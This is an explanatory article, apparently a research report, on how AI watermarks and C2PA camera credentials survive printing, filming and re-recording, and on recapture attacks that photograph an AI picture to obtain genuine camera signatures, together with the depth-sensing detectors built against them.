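The poster's slogan is too short to check for a text watermark. Rijo (2026) reports in *OpenAI text watermark detection drops to 17% after 25% of words change* that OpenAI's detector found the mark in about 80% of 200-token psychology passages and 95% of 400-token ones, at a false positive rate of 1%. The detector did substantially worse on mathematics, because it leaves less freedom in the choice of words. Anthropic gives the example of Newton's *Principia Mathematica*, where only one word can correctly follow "Principia", so the watermark can't affect which word is chosen.

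Changing the words damages a text watermark far more than printing them does. The 17% in Rijo's headline is close to the figure in the last row of the table, where roughly 15% of leaflets would pass a 1% threshold. The match could be a coincidence, since OpenAI's watermark works differently.

A watermark can survive heavier rewriting in a longer text. *On the Reliability of Watermarks for Large Language Models* (2023) found that after people had thoroughly paraphrased a marked text, a detector needed 800 tokens on average to find the mark, at a false positive rate of 1 in 100,000. Paraphrases tend to keep some of the original phrases, which still carry the mark. A translation keeps none of the original words, so the mark is likely to disappear, although a model that marks its output will add a new mark to any translation it makes.

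### Which companies mark text

Text marking spread quickly in 2026. In November 2025, Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Watermarking* (2025), a comparison of eight AI companies, found a text watermark at Google and none at Anthropic. OpenAI had developed one but was still looking into alternatives. A year later, all three companies had one in use or on the way:

| Company | Method | Text it marks | Who can check |
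| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Google | SynthID-Text | Gemini's answers | Approved journalists, media professionals and researchers (as of November 2025) |
| Anthropic | A version of SynthID-Text | Output of supported Claude models, worldwide | Eligible organisations, such as regulators and fact-checkers, and some businesses |
| OpenAI | textGrain | ChatGPT and Codex text for eligible users in the EU; elsewhere, only for API customers who switch it on | Approved researchers and expert organisations |

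Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content* lists supported models going back to Claude Opus 3, though some older ones may not mark text reliably if a developer changes the randomness settings. Meta has released its own watermark, TextSeal, and the French company Mistral published another in December 2026. Mistral's *Keyrings and TextOrca* reports detecting 91% to 95% of marked 256-token answers at a false positive rate of 0.1%.

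Some text is only weakly marked before anyone prints it. To save time, companies often use speculative decoding, in which a small model drafts several tokens and a large model checks them. When the large model rejects a draft, many watermarks lose some of their signal in the replacement. In Sander and colleagues' tests on 200-token answers, speculative decoding cut SynthID-Text's detection rate from 89% to 50%, while their own TextSeal2 went from 91% to 89%. They tested competing watermarks in their own setup, so the gap may differ in the companies' products.

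A passer-by who picks up the leaflet probably can't check it, because these companies restrict access to their text detectors. Each detector detects only its own company's mark, so a fact-checker with access might have to try several.

### Filming a screen

Filming an AI video on a screen adds the same moiré, flicker and tilt to every frame that affect a photograph, and it also changes the timing. If the video runs at 24 frames per second and the phone records at 30, every four original frames are spread over five new ones, so some new frames repeat an original and others may mix two. A watermark that changes from frame to frame can blur or fall out of sync. *Blind Robust Video Watermarking Based on Adaptive Region Selection and Channel Reference* (2022) therefore converts a recording back to its original frame rate before reading the mark. It also puts the mark in parts of the picture that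 tolerate rotation and scaling, and spreads each change over many frequencies so that a little noise can't spoil them all.

Phone video usually has less detail than a photo. A video frame 1,920 pixels wide, filmed from 3 metres away, shows about as much detail as a photo 4,096 pixels wide taken from 6 metres.

Video can compensate by carrying the same payload in every frame, so that a decoder can average its estimates over many frames. Suppose the decoder reads 70% of the bits correctly from one frame, and the errors are random and independent. Under the bell-curve model used earlier for pixels, averaging 9 frames raises the accuracy to 94%, and averaging 36 frames, just over a second of footage, raises it to 99.9%. But averaging can't remove an error that is the same in every frame, such as one caused by stationary glare or a misaligned picture.

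Film studios have relied on watermarks against camcorder piracy for two decades. In 2005 Digital Cinema Initiatives, a joint venture of Hollywood studios, published a technical standard for digital cinemas. Bechtold (2005), in *DRM and movie theaters*, noted that it included detailed rules for watermarks, under the name "forensic marking". CreativePro's *Major Movie Studios Specify Digital Watermarking for Digital Cinema* reports that the standard requires marks in both picture and sound to identify the cinema, the version of the film, and the date and time of the showing. The studio can then trace a pirated recording to a screening. Digital Trends' *Movie Studios to use Digital Watermarking* adds that the marks were designed to survive conversion to analogue, such as copying onto VHS tape.

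Watermarks are easier to recover from a film recorded in a cinema than from a screen filmed in a city square. A mark needs only 35 bits to identify one of half a million screens and any quarter-hour of a year, and a two-hour film can repeat those bits across 172,800 frames. Pirates want a watchable copy, so they have reason to keep the camera steady and the whole screen in view. The studio also has the original film, which it can use to straighten and synchronize the recording. Somebody checking a ten-second clip of an unknown AI video has none of these advantages.

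The cinema reports describe the marks' purpose but give no success rates. No one appears to have published a measurement of how often an AI company's video watermark survives filming either, although Google already puts SynthID on video.

### Through a loudspeaker and a microphone

Sound degrades at each step from loudspeaker to recording. A small loudspeaker plays very low and very high notes weakly or not at all. The room adds echoes, which strengthen some frequencies and weaken others. For example, an echo that travels 1.7 metres further than the direct sound arrives about 5 milliseconds late. This delay is five cycles of a 1,000-hertz tone, so the echo strengthens that tone, but it is five and a half cycles of a 1,100-hertz tone, so the echo weakens that one. A real room has many echoes at once. The microphone then adds noise and may filter out more frequencies.

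Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *DeAR*, trained an audio watermark on a simulation of these effects, much as StegaStamp's developers did for pictures:

y = N(F(E(x)))

Here E adds the echoes of real rooms to the sound x, F keeps only frequencies between 1,000 and 4,000 hertz, and N adds noise. They then hid 100 bits in each of 200 music clips about 11 seconds long, played the clips through a loudspeaker and recorded them with a microphone. They compared DeAR with a watermark from 2018 that also aimed to survive re-recording:

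| Distance | DeAR bit accuracy | 2018 watermark |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 5 cm | 99.2% | 77.1% |
| 20 cm | 98.6% | 82.6% |
| 50 cm | 93.4% | 74.8% |
| 1 m | 92.7% | 66.0% |

DeAR still read 98.6% of the bits when an iPhone replaced the microphone. When the researchers left the echoes out of the training, its accuracy on the iPhone fell to 66%.

These figures are somewhat inflated because the team aligned each recording by trying a range of starting points and keeping the one with the highest bit accuracy, which requires already knowing the message. If they tried all 5,000 audio samples in that range, guessing could have scored around 65%, so the older watermark may have been unreadable at one metre. DeAR's 92.7% is far above that and would make the mark easy to detect. But if errors were independent and the payload had no check bits, the chance of reading all 100 bits correctly would be about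 23% at 20 centimetres and 1 in 2,000 at one metre.

These results are for music, and comparable measurements for speech, whether or not it is AI-generated, are hard to find. Speech is probably harder to mark because it has pauses, where there is no sound to hide a watermark. In *Feature-Aligned Speech Watermarking for Robustness to Reconstruction Distortions*, Li, Peng and colleagues (2026) found that existing speech watermarks, which are kept faint to protect sound quality, do badly when a neural network rebuilds the speech. They made a stronger mark that resembles speech and placed it where someone is talking. They tested it against such networks, but a recording made across a noisy square could be even harder for the mark to survive.

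The question matters more now that supported audio from OpenAI's tools carries SynthID, which OpenAI announced in July in *Advancing content provenance for a safer, more transparent AI ecosystem* (2026). The voice company ElevenLabs is also a SynthID partner, according to Massin's *Google is signing the EU AI Act Code of Practice on Transparency* (2026). OpenAI warns that its checking tool may miss the mark in a clip that is very short or heavily modified. A few seconds of an announcement recorded on a phone from a distance could be both short and heavily modified.

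### Which medium loses least

Marks in text suffer the least accidental damage, because text recognition software can restore most letters exactly. Sound and video come next, in principle, because a long recording gives the decoder many chances to read the same payload. Sound has been measured well at close range, while the evidence for video comes mainly from the cinema industry's experience. A still photograph gives the decoder only one chance, and in Tanvir and colleagues' tests most image watermarks lost a good part of their bits when printed. The experiments used different equipment and distances, so we can't rank the media precisely by comparing their percentages.

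But text is the easiest of the four to remove a mark from deliberately. The organiser could paste the leaflet into a model that adds no watermark, ask it to reword the message, and print the result.

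## Can photographing a fake give it genuine camera credentials?

Someone who wants people to believe the rally happened could show the AI picture on a good television and photograph the screen with a camera that signs its photos. This is called a recapture attack, and it gives the new file a genuine camera signature.

C2PA's *Security Considerations* lists this attack among the threats to the standard. Its example is a photo of an image on a high-definition television. The camera "correctly records and signs what came through the camera lens", and the viewer wrongly assumes the event was real.

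### What the camera vouches for

Each pixel of a camera's sensor measures how much light reaches it from one direction, but not how far the light has travelled. A public square 200 metres deep and a flat poster of it can send almost the same pattern of light into a lens, so the sensor records almost the same numbers for both. The camera signs a record of those numbers. Its signature is evidence about what happened after the light arrived, and is equally valid whatever the light came from.

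A fake can also enter at later points, where signatures and secure hardware offer more protection:

| Where the fake enters | Example | What can stop it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| In the file, after signing | Somebody edits the photo | The file's hash no longer matches |
| Between the sensor and the signature | Somebody feeds the camera data that didn't come from its sensor | Hardware that protects the route from sensor to signature |
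| In front of the lens | Somebody photographs a poster or a screen | Nothing in the signature itself |

*Signing Right Away* (2025) explains the weakness in the middle row. Signing software on an untrusted device can attest only that it received certain pixels, not that they came from the sensor. Young and colleagues consider the problem fairly manageable on phones, since Android and iOS can confirm that the signing software is running unmodified. It is much harder on a PC, whose owner can alter any program. But even perfectly secure hardware would sign a photo of the poster, because light from the poster did reach the sensor.

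### Full, partial and misleading recaptures

*Scoop* (Liu, Farrukh and colleagues, 2025) describes a defence against recapture attacks and distinguishes several kinds of recapture. In a full recapture, everything in the frame comes from a display, which can be a screen, a projection or a print. A partial recapture also contains real things. For example, a person photographed in front of a television showing a famous place may seem to have been there.

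A recapture is misleading if viewers can't see that it contains a display. The stranger's photo shows the poster's edges, a wall and a bus stop, so it is a partial recapture but not misleading. If the stranger stepped forward until the poster filled the frame, the new photo would be a full recapture and probably misleading. Cropping the original photo to the poster would give an image that looks the same, but its credentials would either record the crop or no longer match the file.

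A misleading recapture can be innocent, as when someone photographs a big television during a sports final and friends think the photo was taken at the stadium. The researchers call a misleading recapture malicious only if somebody made the displayed content to deceive. Scoop looks for misleading recaptures, whether or not they are malicious, and leaves the viewer to decide what they mean.

### Can people tell?

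To test whether people can spot misleading recaptures unaided, the researchers showed 43 adults 16 photos each, in random order. Eight were originals and eight were full recaptures from large, high-quality televisions. The participants, students with an average age of 24, read an explanation of what a recapture is and then viewed the photos on a 14-inch laptop.

Participants classified 50.15% of the photos correctly, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. The 95% confidence interval runs from 45.9% to 54.4%, so any average skill was slight. About 44% of participants got exactly eight photos right, a score that coin flips would produce only 20% of the time. One possible reason is that anyone who gave the same answer for every photo would score eight.

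The participants identified 44.2% of the recaptures. The paper also reports that they mistook 56.1% of the originals for recaptures, but the overall accuracy would then have been 44%. The numbers fit if 56.1% is instead the share of originals they identified correctly. In that case, they judged 43.9% of the originals to be recaptures, close to the 44.2% for actual recaptures.

People who don't know that a photo might be a recapture would probably do no better. The study covered only televisions, though. The researchers expect good projections and printed cutouts to fool people too, but didn't test this. A close-up photo of a poster might show its halftone dots, which could reveal the recapture.

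### Comparing measured depth with apparent depth

Scoop uses a time-of-flight sensor, which some recent phones have. The sensor sends out light and measures the delay before it returns. If the round trip takes t seconds and c is the speed of light, the distance is

d = ct / 2

Light from the sensor takes about 13 billionths of a second to reach a poster 2 metres away and return. The sensor measures this delay in many directions at once and produces a depth map, a coarse picture in which each pixel holds a distance.

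Flatness alone is a poor sign of a recapture, because walls, floors and tables are flat too. Scoop therefore also estimates how deep the scene in the photo appears, using an AI model trained to estimate distances from a single picture.

Recaptures fool these models much as they fool people. When the researchers photographed a television with its frame in view, the models correctly estimated a flat surface. When the frame was out of shot, every model they tried estimated the depth of the scene on the screen instead. This error makes the recapture detectable, because the estimated depth differs from the measured depth.

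The comparison works like this:

1. The camera takes the photo and the depth map together and puts the depth map in the signed record.
2. The viewer's software estimates a second depth map from the photo alone.
3. It turns both maps into point clouds, which are sets of points in three-dimensional space.
4. It divides the measured points into regions, each of which forms a continuous surface.
5. For each region, it takes the same pixels from the estimated cloud and checks whether they also form a single surface.
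6. If they don't, it checks whether one surface covers most of the region, for example 90% of it.
7. If that fails too, it moves and rotates one set of points to see whether it can fit the other.
8. It highlights in red any region that fails all of these checks.

Suppose the rally poster fills the frame. The measured points all lie on one flat surface, so the whole picture is a single region. The estimated points range from people a few metres away to buildings at the far end of the square. They form many surfaces, none of which covers 90% of the picture, and no rotation can align them with the flat measured surface, so the software turns the picture red. A photo of a bare wall passes because its measured and estimated points both lie on a flat surface.

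The software compares regions because AI depth estimates are unreliable across a whole scene. They usually capture the shape of one object well but get the distances between objects wrong, so subtracting one depth map from the other would produce mismatches almost everywhere. Comparing regions also lets Scoop pick out a cardboard figure in an otherwise real room.

### Scoop's results

Existing collections of photos with depth data contained few or no recaptures, so the researchers made their own, with 78 recaptures and 44 ordinary scenes. They used three televisions between 65 and 85 inches, a projector, and life-size cardboard cutouts of people, in lighting that ranged from almost dark to bright. Some ordinary scenes included a screen that any viewer would notice, and Scoop should not flag these scenes. The researchers recorded each case on two phones, as a photo and a ten-second video.

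| Phone | Size of photo depth map | Recaptures detected | False alarms |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| iPhone 14 Pro | 768 × 432 | 94.81% | 0.02% |
| iPhone 14 Pro, reduced depth map | 320 × 180 | 90.91% | 17.78% |
| Samsung Galaxy S20 Plus | 310 × 205 | 74.03% | 17.78% |

The 0.02% looks like a mistake for about 2%. With 44 ordinary scenes, even one false alarm would be more than 2%. The other percentages match whole numbers out of 77 recaptures and 45 ordinary scenes (17.78% is 8 out of 45), and 1 out of 45 is 0.022 before it is converted to a percentage. The iPhone version also flagged one of the eight originals from the user study. In 10,000 ordinary photos, a rate of 0.02% would produce 2 false alarms, and a rate of 2.2% would produce about 220. One false alarm in 45 scenes is too little evidence to estimate the rate precisely, and the true figure could be as high as 12%.

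Scoop still did far better than people. On the 16 photos from the user study, it caught all eight recaptures with the iPhone and seven with the Galaxy, and it wrongly flagged one original with each phone.

The Galaxy's lower-resolution depth map may explain most of its false alarms, but not most of its missed recaptures. When the researchers cut the iPhone's map to roughly the Galaxy's size, false alarms rose to the Galaxy's level, but the detection rate stayed above 90%. The type of sensor is a more likely cause of the missed recaptures. The iPhone times the returning light directly, while the Galaxy works out the delay from a shift in the light wave, and light that bounces around before it returns can cause errors in that measurement. The Galaxy did badly with a reflective television. In scenes with several cutouts, or with displays among real objects, its detection rate was less than half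 the iPhone's.

The check is also slow. Estimating the depth of an iPhone photo took 0.3 seconds with a powerful graphics card, but comparing the two point clouds then took 69 seconds on average. The reduced depth map cut the comparison to 3 seconds but caused the extra false alarms. Comparing whole frames instead of regions would also be much faster, but it would miss partial recaptures.

A full-size depth map makes an iPhone photo about 27% larger. On the Galaxy, recording depth increased energy use by 56% per photo and 38% for video. The researchers haven't yet optimised the software. They suggest a server could run the comparison once and attach the result to the photo, so viewers' devices would only have to verify that result.

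### Where depth measurement stops helping

In tests, the phones' depth sensors reached about 8 metres. The researchers consider this enough for most indoor recaptures, because a screen large enough to fill the frame from further away would be very expensive. The range is a serious limit outdoors. If the rally were real, a photographer across the square would be more than 8 metres from most of the crowd, so the sensor couldn't confirm that the scene had depth. It also couldn't show that a billboard 60 metres away was flat.

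The researchers also don't claim that Scoop can detect a three-dimensional prop with the same shape as the thing it imitates, because the prop's measured and apparent depth agree. They expect Scoop to catch crude props and miniatures, but they haven't tested this.

Scoop can't help with subjects that are supposed to be flat, either. A signed contract is flat whether it's on a desk or on a screen, so someone could alter the text, display it and photograph it without causing a mismatch. A fake document may matter as much to a newspaper or a court as a fake photo of a rally.

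If an editor crops the photo, the software has to crop the depth map too. If the editor blurs a face, the software deletes the face's depth so that nobody can reconstruct its shape. An edit may remove depth information but never add any, so an object pasted into the photo has no depth, and Scoop can flag it.

A signed time and place could expose some recaptures without a depth sensor. If the rally photo shows a well-known square but its signed location is a flat in another city, the mismatch suggests a recapture. But many pictures don't show where or when they were taken. GPS also doesn't work indoors, and cheap equipment can fake its signal.

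### Looking for traces of a screen

Other detectors need only the picture, so they can check photos from cameras without a depth sensor, including photos taken years ago. They look for marks that recapture leaves, such as moiré bands, softened edges, and lighting that is brighter on one side of the screen. Most use a neural network trained on original and recaptured images.

*Mitigating S-RAHA* (2026) presents a detector of this type that is small enough to run on the user's own device. It is meant to protect privacy when people get around an app's screenshot block by photographing the screen with another device. The detector checks an image before the user can forward it. It classified 98.89% of the test images correctly, nearly 5 percentage points more than a standard network, but sharp recaptures from modern OLED screens remained difficult.

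The variety of displays limits how far such results carry over. Liu and colleagues note that most of these detectors rely on patterns specific to one kind of display, and that developers have to train them on the exact model of screen. New screens come out all the time, and projections and prints leave different traces from screens. A detector trained on the moiré of televisions may fail to flag a photo of a paper poster.

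In *Chimera*, Park, Vilesov and colleagues defeated detectors that rely on image traces, and Ishizue, Rampazzi and Sugawara (2026) defeated detectors that rely on infrared depth sensors. Passing either check therefore doesn't prove that a scene was real.

### Depth from the main sensor

In August, at the security conference WOOT 2026, Ishizue and colleagues also proposed replacing the infrared sensor with dual-pixel sensors, which many phones already have for autofocus. *Freq-DP Net* (2026), a study of removing fences from photos, explains how these sensors measure depth. Each pixel has a left half and a right half, which receive light through opposite sides of the lens, so a single exposure produces two slightly different views.

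A point in sharp focus lands in the same place in both views, while an out-of-focus point lands in slightly different places. The direction of the shift shows whether the point is in front of or behind the focused distance, and the size shows how far.

The new defence turns these shifts into a depth map and checks whether it is consistent with the colour picture. If the rally poster fills the frame and faces the camera, all of it is at nearly the same distance, so the shift hardly varies. A real square should show different shifts for the people in front and the buildings behind. The colour picture and the depth information come from the same light on the same sensor, so an attacker has no separate depth sensor to deceive.

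In the researchers' experiments, the defence detected every recaptured image and rejected no genuine ones. This is the best result so far, but it comes from the team that designed the method. Perfect scores also don't rule out errors. Even if 100 genuine images produced no false alarms, the true false-alarm rate could still be up to about 3%.

Distant scenes are likely to be harder. In a simple lens focused at distance F, the shift for an object at distance z is proportional to

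|1/F − 1/z|

With the focus at 2 metres and the background at 4 metres, this is 0.25. At 20 and 40 metres, it is 0.025, so the shift is only a tenth as large. A real rally photographed from across a square could therefore look almost as flat in the sensor data as a poster. The method works much better for portraits and indoor scenes.

### What camera makers sell

Sony already offers a depth check because, as its *Camera Authenticity Solution* acknowledges, a digital signature can't distinguish a real three-dimensional subject from a picture on a monitor. Its cameras record depth on the main sensor along with the image and store it in the file. Digital Camera World's *Real cameras can actually fight AI fakes using autofocus* traces the depth data to Focus Map, a feature that shows videographers which parts of a scene are in focus. Sony extended its system to video in October 2025, becoming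 the first camera company to verify video, according to PetaPixel's *Sony Is the First Camera Company to Verify Authenticity of Video Content* (2025).

By May 2026, ten Sony camera models could sign still images if the user had a licence, which Sony sells to news organisations and photojournalists. The depth check runs only on Sony's paid validation site. Newsrooms that subscribe can publish a link to a report of the result, though this feature is still in beta. Someone who opens a Sony-signed photo in an ordinary C2PA tool sees the signature and editing history, but no warning that the camera may have photographed a screen. Sony's description of the check gives no error rates, so it is hard to compare with Scoop.

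Canon began introducing its own system in Europe, the Middle East and Africa in May 2026, for the EOS R1 and EOS R5 Mark II. Canon (2026) lists the system's functions as managing provenance records, issuing certificates, adding trusted time-stamps and verifying a picture's history. None of these would reveal that the camera had photographed a screen.

### Nikon's different failure

Nikon had trouble with its signing system in 2025 for a reason other than recapture. In August it released software that let the Z6 III sign photos, and on September 4 it confirmed a flaw that the photographer Adam Horshack had found. Horshack later got the camera to sign an AI image of a pug flying an aeroplane. PetaPixel's *Nikon Can’t Fully Solve the Z6 III’s C2PA Problems Alone* (2025) stresses that the signed image was an exact digital copy, not a photo of a screen. The camera's record was false because it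 had signed data that never came through its lens, whereas the record of a recaptured poster is true.

Nikon suspended the service and revoked every certificate it had issued. Photographers who had done nothing wrong lost the credentials on their pictures too. Cameras that already had a certificate could still sign new photos until their owners connected them to Nikon's cloud service.

Revocation also works only if validators check for it, and the available tools didn't do so by default. When Horshack turned the check on, his fake failed validation. *Verifying Provenance of Digital Media* reports that versions 2.2 to 2.4 of the standard don't require conforming validators to check for revoked certificates.

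A manufacturer can fix a faulty camera and withdraw its certificates, but a recapture involves no fault. The key is still secret, the camera has worked as intended, and any other signing camera could take the same picture.

### What the standard's defenders reply

Supporters of C2PA can fairly answer that recapture doesn't break any of the standard's promises, because credentials attest to a source and its edits and were never offered as proof that a scene is real. C2PA classifies the television example as an attack on "human assumptions" rather than a technical attack. Young and colleagues, whose company co-founded C2PA, write that validated provenance is "not proof that the content is true" and that trust in the content depends on trust in the signer. *Authenticated Contradictions from Desynchronized Provenance and Watermarking* is more critical of the standard but describes its guarantee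 similarly.

Even this limited guarantee makes forgery harder. Software can produce thousands of fakes an hour, but somebody has to stage each recapture by hand. The signed record can also give investigators a camera and a time to ask about. A newspaper that knows the photographer could ask for the pictures taken just before and after, which a forger would also have to fake. The obstacle is modest, though, since the attack needs only a television and a phone on a stand, as Liu and colleagues point out.

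The reply is less convincing about how people will interpret the credentials. Sony advertises its signature check as a way to tell camera images from AI-generated ones. A photo of the rally poster is both, because a camera took it and AI generated what it shows. The user study suggests that viewers won't notice the problem themselves, so many will rely on what they think the credential means. If the AI picture's watermark survives in the photo, a checker may find two signals that seem to conflict.

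C2PA tools could reduce the confusion by showing separately that a camera took the picture and whether anyone has checked the scene for depth. The security levels that C2PA introduced in version 2.3 rate only how well a device protects its key and signing software, so a photo of the poster from a very secure camera could carry the highest rating.

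## What does a detector's answer about a photographed copy prove?

A detector may find a watermark in the stranger's photo of the rally poster, or it may find nothing. A tool that searches online repositories may also recover the original manifest, and one that reads several signals may return conflicting results. None of these results settles whether the rally happened, but some are strong evidence.

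### The odds after a result

The following example rests on four assumptions, which are illustrative and not measurements:

- The picture on the poster is equally likely to be AI-made or not.
- 40% of AI pictures carry a mark that the detector can read.
- 70% of those marks survive printing and photographing.
- The detector reports a mark in 0.1% of photos that contain no readable mark.

Out of 10,000 such photos, 5,000 show AI pictures. Of these, 2,000 started with a readable mark and 1,400 still have one. The detector raises about four false alarms among the other 3,600 AI pictures, and five among the 5,000 pictures that AI didn't make.

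| | Mark reported | No mark reported |
| --- | --- | --- |
| AI picture | 1,404 | 3,596 |
| Other picture | 5 | 4,995 |

If the detector reports a mark, the chance that the picture is AI-made rises from 50% to 99.6% (1,404 out of 1,409). If it reports nothing, the chance falls only to about 42% (3,596 out of 8,591).

The same calculation works for any starting odds:

odds afterwards = odds before × P(result if AI-made) / P(result if not)

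Here a positive result multiplies the odds that the picture is AI-made by about 281, and a negative one multiplies them by 0.72. The next table varies the survival rate, and its last column uses a starting probability of 1% instead of 50%.

| Marks that survive | AI-made after a negative, from 50% | AI-made after a positive, from 50% | AI-made after a positive, from 1% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
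| 100% | 37.5% | 99.8% | 80% |
| 70% | 42% | 99.6% | 74% |
| 30% | 47% | 99.2% | 55% |
| 10% | 49% | 97.6% | 29% |
| 1% | 49.9% | 83% | 5% |

If a picture is equally likely to be AI-generated or not before the test, a positive result is convincing even when only a tenth of marks survive, though there are far fewer positives. A negative result is weak evidence in every row. Even if every mark survived, a picture that tested negative would still have a 37.5% chance of being AI-generated, because 60% of AI pictures had no readable mark to begin with. Photographing the poster again from closer up can help if the first photo was bad, but not if the poster has no mark.

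How much a positive result proves depends mostly on the starting probability and the false positive rate. If halftone dots raised the false positive rate to 1%, a positive would still raise a starting probability of 50% to 97%, but it would raise one of 1% to only 22%. A newsroom that checks every photo it receives is closer to the 1% case than one that checks a single photo it already suspects.

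Some of the companies' own explanations fit this arithmetic better than others. Google's *Verify AI-generated images, videos, and audio*, a help page for its Gemini app, says that if the app finds no SynthID mark, Google's AI didn't create or edit the image. That is too strong for a photographed poster. Suppose every Google picture carries a mark, 70% of marks survive, and there is an even chance that Google's AI made this picture. After a negative result, that chance is still 23%. The same page later says that a mark may become undetectable after many alterations. The public SynthID portal is worded more carefully. According to Rijo, its FAQ says that a negative doesn't entirely rule out AI and advises people to collect more than one piece of evidence.

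OpenAI has also changed how it explains a positive result, and the newer wording suits a photo of a poster much better. In May 2026, PetaPixel's *OpenAI Gets Serious About Detecting Fake Images* quoted OpenAI telling users that a detected signal meant the image "was generated by OpenAI tools". OpenAI now describes a signal as evidence that one of its tools probably processed the content, and adds that this doesn't show how much of the content, if any, AI made.

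### A real street with an AI picture in it

Suppose a tourist photographs a real traffic accident beneath an AI-made billboard. If the billboard's watermark survives in the photo, a detector may report it. The report is correct, but anyone who takes it to mean that the photo is AI-generated will wrongly dismiss the accident as fake. The 99.6% in the example is the chance that AI made the picture on display, and it doesn't measure whether the scene around that picture is fake.

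Google tells users that a mark means its AI created or edited "all or part" of an image. Knowing which part would be more useful. *Watermark Anything with Localized Messages* (Sander, Fernandez and colleagues, 2024) describes a dilemma for any detector that gives one answer per image. If a small marked area is enough for a positive, an artist who used AI to fill in one corner gets the same result as someone who generated the whole picture. If it isn't enough, people can hide a mark by pasting the marked picture into a larger one.

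Their watermark, WAM, avoids a single answer by scoring every pixel. The detector counts a pixel as marked if its score passes a threshold, which produces a map of the marked areas. It then calculates

share marked = number of marked pixels / total number of pixels

and the user decides how large a share should count. In most of the tests, the researchers set this at 7%. If the map were accurate, the rally poster, which fills a fifth of the stranger's photo, would make the whole photo count as marked. A billboard that filled 5% of the frame would not, but it would still show up on the map.

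When only 10% of a small image carried the mark, WAM recovered 31 of the 32 message bits on average. It could also separate five different messages in five parts of one image, which would help with a photo showing several AI posters. The separation still worked after the researchers mirrored the image and changed its contrast, but failed when they added JPEG compression. The marked areas in these tests were pieces of a picture at its original scale, whereas a photo of a billboard contains a whole marked picture that the camera has shrunk and tilted.

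An outside test was less favourable to WAM. Yao, Poór and colleagues (2026), in *What Breaks Local Watermarks?*, put five watermarks through 55 kinds of digital change, using 800 images in which the marked area averaged between 9% and 15% of the picture. They measured how well a map fits with

overlap score = area in both the map and the true region / area in either

If the poster covers 20% of a photo, the map covers 25%, and 18% lies in both, the score is 18/27, or 67%. On unaltered images, WAM scored 29% and MaskWM, a rival introduced in *Mask Image Watermarking* (2025), scored 90%. After changes such as rotation, cropping and perspective shifts, WAM's score fell to 9% and MaskWM's to 74%. Adding an alignment signal raised those scores to 19% for WAM and 85% for MaskWM, but made the marks more visible.

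One of the 55 changes resembles a billboard in a street. Software shrank the marked picture, placed it on a larger canvas, and had an AI model fill in the surroundings. MaskWM then recovered the message hardly better than guessing, with or without the alignment signal. The AI model may have caused part of this failure, because Yao and colleagues found that such models can subtly redraw pixels they were supposed to leave alone. A camera doesn't do that, but it adds blur and noise. The benchmark included no photographs of prints or screens.

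A map can also highlight the right area without detecting the watermark. When the researchers replaced the whole marked area with AI-generated content, none of the message was readable, yet WAM's map matched the area with a score of 91%. That is far better than its score on untouched images, so WAM was probably detecting traces of the edit. A map that highlights a billboard might likewise reflect something else that distinguishes the billboard from the street, such as moiré.

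According to Rijo, the public SynthID portal identifies marked segments in video and audio, but for an image it reports only whether a mark exists. Kohli (2025) announced in *SynthID Detector* that the early version for testers would show which areas of an image were most likely to carry a mark.

A checker can partly make up for this by hand. Google advises anyone checking a screenshot to crop it tightly around the picture and to avoid collages. With the stranger's photo, the checker could upload the poster alone, and then the photo with the poster painted over. Finding a mark in the first image but not the second suggests that the mark came from the poster. As with any negative result, finding no mark in the second image is little evidence about the rest of the scene. The Gemini app allows about ten image checks a day, which is enough for this but not for every image a newsroom receives.

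### When the original record turns up

A recovered manifest can show that a picture existed before the event it supposedly depicts, which a yes-or-no detector can't. If someone presents a poster as a photo of Saturday's rally, but the manifest has a trusted time-stamp from the Thursday before, the picture can't show the rally.

The manifest can't prove that the poster shows exactly the picture its signer signed. Young and colleagues worked out what a validator might find when a company signs a picture in a secure online service, adds a watermark and stores a fingerprint. They list 60 combinations of manifest, watermark and fingerprint results, including ones caused by attacks and faults. Only 20 give high confidence. In 16 of those, the file has a manifest and its hash matches. In the other four, the watermark leads to a stored manifest whose hash matches the file. A fingerprint match alone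 never gives high confidence.

All 20 therefore depend on a matching hash, which a photo of the poster can't have. If the phone doesn't sign its photos and the company's databases are working, four of the 60 combinations remain:

| Watermark | Fingerprint | Verdict in the study | Confidence |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Leads to the manifest | Matches | Media modified | Low |
| Leads to the manifest | No match | Indeterminate | Low |
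| Not found | Matches | Media modified | Lowest |
| Not found | No match | Indeterminate | Cannot be asserted |

Even the first row gets only low confidence, because a small edit can change a picture's meaning without changing its fingerprint. Someone could have rewritten the slogan on one banner in the rally picture before printing it, and both the watermark and the fingerprint might still lead to the original manifest.

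"Low confidence" here means that the validator can't confirm that the file is an exact copy of what the company signed. It doesn't measure how likely the picture is to be AI-made, which is what most people would ask about the poster. In the earlier example, a surviving watermark made it 99.6% likely that the picture was AI-made, although the photo could never rate higher than the first row of this table.

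### Who should see a weak result

Young and colleagues suggest that public tools should show only high-confidence results, or at least clearly separate the weaker ones. They worry that people will trust a weak result too much, and that others will exploit this. For example, if someone tries to discredit a real photo by making a trivial AI edit, a checker that reads only the watermark will link the whole photo to AI. If the photo also has a valid manifest, the checker could show a thumbnail of the original and the spot that changed, so users could judge the edit themselves.

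They would still share weaker results with forensic investigators. An investigator can compare a possible match with the original picture, ask the printer for the file, and treat the watermark as one piece of evidence among several, while a member of the public may see only a label.

Public detectors also help attackers. Somebody who wants to remove a mark can alter a picture slightly, test it, and repeat until the detector finds nothing. This is called an oracle attack. The study recommends defences such as using several watermarks or separate keys before opening a detector to everyone. A forger with a poster could similarly test photos taken from different distances and publish one in which the detector finds no mark.

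But hiding weak results is unusually harmful for printed pictures. A photo of a poster can never produce a high-confidence link to the original, whereas a file shared online might one day keep its manifest until it reaches the viewer. A tool that followed the advice strictly would show nothing for any photographed poster, even one with a clearly detectable watermark. Most people who walk past a poster have no investigator to consult, and they might take the lack of a result as reassurance.

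The study allows for exceptions. It says some tools may need to pass on weaker signals to groups such as journalists. It also says people may come to distrust pictures without provenance, and tools might then need to show openly when they can't establish a picture's origin. Otherwise viewers could dismiss genuine footage of human rights abuses because the person filming had no signing device.

For posters, showing a watermark result seems easier to justify than showing a fingerprint match, which can link a photo to an unrelated picture that merely looks similar. If false alarms on prints are rare, a surviving watermark can support the label "A picture in this photo probably came from an AI tool", but not "This photo is AI-generated".

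### When two valid signals disagree

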